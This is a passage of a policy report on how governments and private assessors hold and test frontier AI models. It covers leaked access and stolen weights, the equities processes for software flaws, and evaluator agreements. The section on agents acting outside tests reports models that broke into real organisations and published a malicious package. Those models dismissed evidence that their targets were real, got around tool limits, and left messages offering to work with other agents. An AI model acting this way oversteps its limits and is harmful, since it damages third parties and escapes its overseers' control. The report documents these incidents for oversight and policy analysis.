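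*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the forum had got in. His point about how many people had access also applies to government testing, because a developer that lends a model to an evaluator also relies on the evaluator's contractors and on visiting staff from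 other agencies.

The group was reportedly still using Mythos two weeks after the announcement. A developer can close an account at once, but only after learning that the wrong people are using it.

### Stolen weights

The best-documented leaks of model weights involved models that were not especially dangerous and whose developers had chosen to share the weights with some outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

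Developers treat the theft of more capable models as an ongoing danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists it among the usual risks and says the company judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Moving a copy to a government network would create a second place to protect, where the developer's measures would not apply.

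A model's weights are also small enough to carry away. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The CIA could not tell whether it had lost about a fifth of a terabyte of data or 34 terabytes.

Hosted access and weights leak differently:

| | Misused hosted access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | Use of the model through an account | A copy of the model |
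| Where it can happen | At every account with access | Wherever someone stores a copy |
| What the developer can see | The requests, if it looks | Nothing after the theft |
| Safeguards | Whatever the developer applies to that account | The thief can retrain the model to remove them |
| What ends it | The developer closes the account | Nothing the developer can do |

Hosted access may well leak more often than weights, because it can involve thousands of accounts, while very few people need to handle weights. Each leak should do less harm, though, because the developer can monitor the thief's use of the model and cut it off at any time. Hosted access does not protect the exploits and other by-products that a test leaves on the evaluator's computers.

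### Agents that act outside the test

An AI agent can also cause harm outside a test without anyone stealing the model. Its developer and evaluator keep full custody, but the agent exposes outsiders to a capability that only testers were meant to use.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

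The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. In four runs it obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
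- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

All three models had been given a practice exercise to find a hidden piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular, which had built the environment, knew this, much as the laboratories that received Dugway's anthrax did not know that some of the spores were alive.

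Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in tests that the same partner had built.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the breaches were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, since the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September it reported that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and too willing to cause harm to finish the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

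Newer models did better in a simulated version of that test, but not well. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real networks, because the models harmed others only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

Nobody noticed the breaches while they were happening, including the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach. Members of Congress complained in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that one April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking, but it started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

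AISI's incident in the same month was different because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 per cent. These rates are rough because the runs influenced each other. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with accounts that later agents found and used, so harm had begun to spread between runs over the open internet.

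In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of further, milder cases from the company's tests and its own daily use of Claude. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

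Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier breaches and says the ones it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It informed the agencies and the White House, and withheld the names of the organisations to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House responded with a directive for AI companies to secure their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

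Some of the October cases happened during ordinary work, so a government agency that uses a capable agent for routine web research could cause a similar incident, even if it never runs a hacking test. Hosted access offers limited protection, because the developer can stop the model but cannot undo what it has already done to someone else's computer.

### How the chance of a leak adds up

Each extra holder and each extra year gives a capability another chance to escape. Suppose that every holder has a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year. The chance that at least one leak happens is

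**1 − 0.98^(n × t)**

where n is the number of holders and t is the number of years.

| Arrangement | Holder-years (n × t) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| One holder for 30 days | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| Five holders for 30 days | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| One holder for five years | 5 | 10% |
| Five holders for five years | 25 | 40% |

The break-even rule for testing assumed a single holder, so when several agencies want their own copies, a government should use the combined risk across all holders. That includes the developer, which keeps the weights either way. If the developer's annual risk is also 2 per cent, the chance of an escape within five years is about 10 per cent when only the developer holds the weights and about 45 per cent when five agencies also hold them.

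The 2 per cent figure is invented. Nobody has good data on how often such holdings leak, and the known cases are an undercount because careful thefts go undetected. The formula also assumes that all holders are equally secure and all leaks equally bad, so it suits model weights better than hosted access, which the developer can cut off after a leak.

The calculation's most important assumption is that a leak at one holder makes a leak at another no more or less likely. In practice, holders share contractors, software and staff. If the five agencies could only fail together, the chance of a leak over five years would drop from 40 per cent to 10, the same as for a single holder. But sharing a supplier usually gives a thief a new way in, which raises each agency's risk above 2 per cent a year. Anthropic's four incidents show how one partner's mistake can recur across several tests.

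The formula also assumes that the risk is constant over time, which probably makes short loans look too safe. The forum group gained access to Mythos on the day of its announcement, and LLaMA's weights leaked in about a week. New accounts, machines and staff all create chances for mistakes. If setting up each loan added a 1 per cent chance of a leak, a 30-day loan would carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent, seven times the figure in the table. At that rate, an evaluator that took 60 such loans in a row, each of a new model, would have about an even chance of leaking at least one of them.

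## Who decides about software flaws found in tests

When a model finds a zero-day during a test on real software, the evaluator has to decide what to do about the flaw, even if it keeps the exploit secure. It can tell the software's maker, who can repair the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret so that police or intelligence officers can use it. Keeping it secret, whether deliberately or by doing nothing, leaves other users exposed to anyone else who finds it.

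The United States and Britain each have a standing procedure for this choice, which both call an equities process. In the American process, "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw, while in Britain GCHQ uses "equity" to mean the flaw itself.

### The American process

The rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually known as the charter. It gives priority to disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and it treats a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it. A flaw goes through these steps:

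1. *Submission.* The agency that has the flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. *Notice.* The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
3. *Discussion.* If an agency objects, the agencies involved talk within seven business days and look for a compromise.
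4. *Vote.* Unresolved cases go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. *Appeal.* An agency that loses the vote can take the case to the National Security Council's usual process for settling disputes.
6. *Action.* If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

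Ten bodies sit on the board: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has a vote.

The agencies weigh four kinds of consideration. Defensive considerations include how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and with other countries if it became public that the government knew of the flaw. The government can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as circulating protective advice without revealing the flaw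 or limiting how agencies use it.

Section 5.4 of the charter exempts some flaws from this procedure. The exemptions concern sensitive operations and agreements with foreign or private partners, including nondisclosure agreements, and the details are in a classified annex. The agency that holds an exempt flaw keeps its own record and reports to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many such flaws each agency has.

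The main later change came in 2019, when Congress required yearly reports by law. The intelligence committees receive the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they exempted from the process. The public receives less information. The first public figures showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had first gone through the process in an earlier year, but did not include the number it kept secret.

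### The British process

GCHQ published its process for handling software flaws in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies examines a flaw first, then an Equity Board considers it, bringing in other departments as needed. The board refers some cases to an oversight committee chaired by the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive branch. The board's own chair usually comes from the centre too. According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, officials review every decision within twelve months.

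GCHQ starts from the position that disclosing a flaw serves the national interest. To keep a flaw secret, it must find "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the use of surveillance powers. GCHQ exempts some flaws from this process, including those that a foreign partner has already considered under a similar process and then shared.

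The American board spreads its votes more widely, while the British system has cyber defence officials in the chair and an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO first took on that role at the request of GCHQ's director, and regulations gave it a legal basis in December 2022. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO asked how far GCHQ was assessing their combined risk over time. IPCO's capacity is limited. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists this oversight among several duties it has taken on without extra money, and its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4 per cent.

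### Flaws found by a model under evaluation

Neither process was written with AI in mind, but the American one is broad enough to cover flaws that AI finds. Its charter applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, whether a person or a model found it, and binds all agencies and their contractors. A zero-day that a model finds during a CAISI test should go to the secretariat, unless the software's maker already knows about it.

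It is harder to say when the government knows about a flaw. A model may report hundreds of possible flaws, some of them false alarms, and someone has to check each one. The charter requires an agency to submit a flaw as soon as practicable after deciding that it qualifies, but sets no deadline for that decision. An agency that left a model's output unread could hold many real zero-days without having decided to keep any of them.

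The charter also excludes misconfigurations, which are mistakes owners make in setting up a product. This matters for AI because a model breaking into a network often combines software flaws with poor settings and weak passwords. A government could keep a misconfiguration secret without any review, even if thousands of organisations had made the same mistake.

In Britain, the process covers flaws that analysts find "at GCHQ or elsewhere within government", which could include AISI. But IPCO defines an equity as a flaw known to GCHQ, so a flaw known only to AISI would not go through it. AISI could report the flaw directly to the software's maker. If its staff told the National Cyber Security Centre first, GCHQ would know about the flaw, and it could then be kept secret.

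A nondisclosure agreement with the model's developer could keep a flaw from going to a vote. The White House's June order lists "nondisclosure" among the terms on which developers may lend their models. The obvious purpose is to protect the developer's own secrets, but an agreement that covered everything the model produced would also cover a flaw in another company's software, and Section 5.4 would then apply. The agreement would not break an absolute duty, because the charter contains none, but it would move the decision from ten bodies to the agency and the developer.

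Developers will usually want such flaws fixed, and Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for that purpose. The agency is more likely to find the exception convenient. An agreement can avoid the problem by stating that flaws in third parties' products are not confidential.

### The NSA, Mythos and Microsoft

Digital Today relayed a Bloomberg report of 30 April 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA was comparing Mythos with its other tools and liked its speed. Officials did not disclose which flaws Mythos had found or whether the agency already knew of them.

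If Mythos found a serious new flaw in Windows during these tests, the NSA's testers would know first. Anthropic might know too, if it could see the model's answers, but Microsoft would not. The NSA would submit the flaw, with its own recommendation, to a secretariat that it runs. Homeland Security or the Treasury could object and force a vote. Microsoft has no seat on the board and could not argue its case or learn that the flaw was under review.

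The NSA could therefore lawfully withhold the flaw by persuading the other agencies to agree or by fitting it into an exception. It could also do so for a while by being slow to confirm that the flaw was real.

Microsoft was searching the same software with the same model. Anthropic gave about 50 full-time Microsoft employees access to Mythos, according to ProPublica. Microsoft also had its own source code, so it had a good chance of finding at least some of the flaws the NSA found. Any flaw that both found would drop out of the equities process, because the maker would know about it.

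Microsoft wrote in April that flaws it finds with AI go through its existing Security Response Center, which releases fixes monthly and urgent ones separately. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) adds that the centre handles thousands of reports a year from the company's engineers and independent researchers, and is automating more of the checking. The NSA can also report flaws to the centre, but it decides whether to do so.

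The NSA has disclosed a serious flaw to a vendor before. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates (PubKGroup's *The NSA Discovered a Severe Flaw in Microsoft Windows 10* reprints the announcement). Earlier, it had kept the flaw behind EternalBlue for intelligence work. After WannaCry, Microsoft compared the loss of that tool to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, as Fortune (2017) reported. These cases don't settle what the NSA would do with a flaw that Mythos found.

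### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm the flaws that organisations find, decide which repairs should come first, and coordinate the search so that organisations do not duplicate each other's scans.

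The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days late. The White House (2026) said it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would run the programme day to day, how it would protect the data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

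Section 2(d) of Trump's order covers the distribution of patches, so the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) went too far when it complained, shortly after he signed it, that the order "says nothing about how those vulnerabilities reach defenders". But the section does not require any agency to hand over the flaws it holds, and it does not mention the equities process. The NSA could therefore help run the clearinghouse without submitting any flaws to it.

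The clearinghouse could also give the government new flaws to keep secret. If a bank reported a flaw in Microsoft's software to Gold Eagle before telling Microsoft, the government would have learned of a flaw that was not public, and the charter would allow the board to restrict that knowledge. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), a redacted copy of an earlier version of the policy, expressly included flaws that private companies had disclosed to the government. There is no evidence that an agency has kept a flaw sent to Gold Eagle secret. A company worried about this could report the flaw to the software's maker first, so that the government could not choose to withhold it.

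China has deliberately built a pipeline that sends newly found software flaws to the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for attacks, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

### Disclosure by default or retention case by case

Both governments officially prefer disclosure, so people mainly disagree about how often to make exceptions. Supporters of a strong default of disclosure point out that a flaw in common software exposes a country's own hospitals and companies as well as its enemies. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, accepts that governments will sometimes keep flaws secret but wants them to start from a presumption of disclosure. The group's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* praises the British process for starting from that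 presumption.

The argument for keeping some flaws secret is that they help agencies gather intelligence. Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the American charter, wanted agencies to be able to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, called disclosing everything "naïve". In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the centre left GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would go on finding flaws and his staff would see fewer of them. Levy's argument is a good reason to give defenders a say in the decision, but it does not show that any particular flaw is worth keeping secret.

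Both positions developed when flaws were scarce. In 2016 the researcher Jason Healey estimated that the NSA held dozens of flaws in total, as Fortune (2016) reported. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, one Microsoft product. Discussing all 231 for ten minutes each would take the Equities Review Board more than 38 hours. Most flaws would never reach the board, but the agencies would still have to examine each one within five business days.

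The argument for keeping flaws secret weakens as more people use capable models. Others are more likely to find the same flaw, so a secret lasts for less time, and the software's users are unprotected in the meantime. IAPS expects single zero-days to lose strategic value for this reason, while states with plenty of computing power may become able to find flaws in a target's software on demand. An agency that can find new flaws when it needs them loses less by reporting the ones it has.

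The exception is a model that only the government and a few partners can use. Flaws found with it seem safe to keep only until the model, or an equally good one, becomes public, because rivals cannot repeat the search before then. In May, Microsoft's managers were assuming that the rest of the world would catch up with Mythos by the end of that month. A yearly review of a retained flaw is far too slow when the lead lasts only weeks.

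A shortage of people to fix flaws makes disclosure difficult. By mid-May Microsoft had not patched most of the critical and important flaws that Mythos had found in its popular products. ProPublica reports that the SharePoint staff planned to fix the critical flaws first, turn to the important ones in August, then start on about 300 moderate ones. Microsoft's monthly release grew from 173 fixes in April to more than 600 in July. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software have far less capacity than Microsoft.

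Releasing a fix also puts users who have not installed it at risk, because attackers can study the fix to work out the flaw. According to figures cited by IAPS, the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. In a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15 per cent installed patches at least monthly. An evaluator that reported every flaw to the software's maker at once, without ranking the flaws or helping to fix them, might add to the backlog of repairs and protect few people.

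Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into the equivalent of a severe one. This is a reason to doubt an argument that supporters of retention could make, that reporting the three-hundredth moderate flaw changes nothing and an agency may as well keep it. Microsoft replied to Nguyen that it has long taken chaining into account. A board that judges flaws one at a time could approve keeping each of the four as a minor risk. IPCO raised this weakness with GCHQ in 2019, before models could find and combine flaws so quickly.

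Slow repairs also make the two positions harder to distinguish. An agency that reports a flaw to Microsoft can still exploit it until customers install the fix, and the charter's public text does not clearly forbid that. When a flaw waits months for repair, the agency could count it as disclosed and still use it against targets for most of that time.

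## The terms that bind AI evaluators today

The equities processes cover flaws that a test uncovers, while agreements between developers and evaluators cover the model itself. Governments keep most of the wording of these agreements secret. For anyone worried about drift or leaks, the terms that matter most are a purpose limit (a binding rule that the model be used only for testing), a bar on passing the model or its output to others, an end date, a duty to delete, an outside audit, and penalties for evaluators that break the rules.

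### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release, study with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest improvements together with its British counterpart. Later that year the two institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results.

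In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and instructed it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, assess foreign models, and work with other agencies, including the intelligence community. CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to match its new instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, and in May 2026 it signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The change of purpose was declared and the companies agreed to it, so it was not mission creep. Outsiders can compare only the announcements, whose focus shifted from safety research in 2024 to national security and international competition in 2026.

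NIST also says that the agreements were drafted with the "flexibility" to respond quickly to advances in AI. This is sensible because new models can make a contract outdated within months. But loose wording does little to limit the purposes for which an agency uses a model, since the agency can interpret it to cover new activities. NIST's announcement gives no end date for access and doesn't mention deletion requirements, audits or penalties. The agreements may still include all of these, since a company's lawyers would probably ask for protections before handing over a model that lacks safeguards.

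Sharing within the government is part of the design. The founding members of CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 included the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of the department's national laboratories. A visiting NSA evaluator could learn which prompts and agent software bring out a model's hacking ability. CAISI has not said whether visitors may take such methods, or any exploits, back to their own agencies.

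Some general laws apply whatever the agreements contain. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. An official who leaked a model's weights would probably violate the Act, but one who used the model to hack into a foreign network would not, because that discloses no confidential information. The Act also allows officials to share the information with another agency if some other rule authorises it.

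The people who apply the agreements have changed too. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most people still know it by its old initials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's.

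Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. For a developer, the move raises the more practical question of whether an agreement signed with a measurement institute limits what White House staff may do with the results.

CAISI's agreements and the White House's testing framework are both secret, so outsiders can't check the terms. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce the key documents.

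### Nuclear testing at the Energy Department

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, tests whether AI models could help someone build one. In 2024 Anthropic gave it access to Claude in a top-secret environment. Only people with the right clearances can judge the answers properly, so this work is the clearest example for those who argue that the state must do some testing itself.

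Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear technology, without the NNSA sharing its secrets or Anthropic sharing its customers' conversations. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could safely share, and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to test the classifier. The company reported in August 2025 that the classifier sorted about 96 per cent of them correctly. The resulting safeguard is of little use to an attacker.

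American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. If a model gave a tester a useful answer about weapon design, the answer could be classified, and the developer might never see it. Officials who leak such information face long prison sentences. These penalties protect the government's secrets rather than the company's model. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the terms under which the agency used Claude.

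The Energy Department also uses frontier models in its own work. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The department acquired the model openly, for use rather than testing, but like the NSA it has both testers and users of the same company's models.

### The UK AI Security Institute

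AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It is part of a government department, has no statute of its own, and has said from the start that it is not a regulator. The department signed and published memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but these are voluntary statements of intent and are not legally binding. The terms for particular tests are not public.

Access therefore depends on the companies, and lately on the American government too. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier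 model that comes out". Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly.

The request would delay AISI's tests rather than prevent them. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. The request also bears on Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments. Whatever the secret framework's terms, a White House office has reportedly been deciding which government gets to test models first. Two years earlier, the American and British institutes had tested models side by side.

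AISI's links with the security services are partly public. In 2023, the director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it announced closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national security community, and a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office. As with the April report about British intelligence and Mythos, it is unclear whether these partners only advise AISI or may also use the models that companies lend it.

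British criminal law partly serves as a purpose limit. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorised access to a computer and has no general exemption for research or testing. An AISI employee who knowingly used a model to access a stranger's network without authorisation would risk prosecution, even with a good reason. The offence requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, so it would not cover an accident like AISI's in July. It also would not stop a colleague from an intelligence agency who has a warrant.

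AISI has published more about containing agents than about guarding the models it borrows. Its 2025 sandboxing toolkit sorts tests by how well they isolate the agent's tools, the machine it runs on and the network around it. A developer could not learn from the toolkit who inside the institute can use a model without safeguards, or how long AISI keeps the transcripts. AISI also published its own report on the July incident, though no law required it to.

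### The EU AI Office

Of these governments, only the European Union has a legal right of access to a model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check a company's compliance with the act if the documents it has supplied are not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can ask for access through the developer's interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights or versions with safeguards removed, so a developer could dispute a demand for either.

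The EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the European market, so the AI Office can compel access mainly to models that customers already use. CAISI can see unreleased models because companies volunteer them. A company that refuses a lawful demand from the AI Office can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act as adopted, those fines have applied since August 2026.

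Each AI Office request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and a period "within which access is to be provided". That period is the developer's deadline for granting access and does not set an end date for the AI Office's access.

Article 78 governs what officials do with the information they obtain. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The article covers everybody involved in applying the act, including any independent experts the Commission appoints to run evaluations. The Commission has set aside about €9 million for outside technical help. Under Article 78, it may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed arrangements that guarantee adequate secrecy.

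This is the closest provision in the public texts to the surveillance act's testing clause, but it is looser. An official decides when the data is no longer needed, and the article does not distinguish between a score and an exploit. The official could reasonably keep a transcript for years in case the company appealed a fine.

The Commission must set out detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how it selects experts, in separate implementing rules. Those rules are the natural place for an end date and for limits on who may handle a dangerous result. The act's fines apply only to developers, so they do not deter misuse by evaluators. Commission staff are subject to ordinary disciplinary rules and a duty of professional secrecy.

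### Private assessors inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently had deeper access than most governments have disclosed having. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already worked closely with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, read a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. According to METR, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses.

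In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. METR has published its general approach to protecting confidential information separately from the agreement.

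In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

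Evaluators in OpenAI's pilot have less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot "much more restrictive". Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment. He also notes that no one forced OpenAI to run it.

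The four agreements differ:

- *Transluce* gets six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the devices and workspace, and pays for computing but not for the work. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
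- *Apollo Research* has six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their own controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
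- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- *Goodfire*, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment.

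Under Transluce's terms, disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee also receives the unredacted report. Transluce and Apollo can both tell the public when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

These terms mostly protect the independence of the findings, while the six terms in this comparison concern custody of the model. On-site work avoids much of the custody problem without a written rule, because an assessor who uses the company's devices has no copy to delete when the six weeks end.

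### The terms compared

In this table "not public" means that the parties have not announced such a term. It may still exist.

| Arrangement | Purpose limit | Limits on sharing | End date | Deletion | Outside audit | Penalty for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and developers | Not public | Other agencies may take part; further terms not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Criminal law on trade secrets; contract terms not public |
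| Energy Department (nuclear) | Not public | Secrecy law covers weapons information; terms for the model not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Prison for leaking nuclear secrets; contract terms not public |
| AISI and developers | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | General criminal law; contract terms not public |
| EU AI Office | Partial: each request must state its purpose | Yes, with exceptions | None in Article 92 | Yes, once the data is no longer needed | No special auditor; EU courts can review decisions | None in the act; staff rules apply |
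| METR at Anthropic | Not public | Narrow redactions in reports | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed subject | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Six weeks | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed subject | Redactions; limits on reporting what staff say | Four months | Not public | Not public | Not public |
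| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed subject | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

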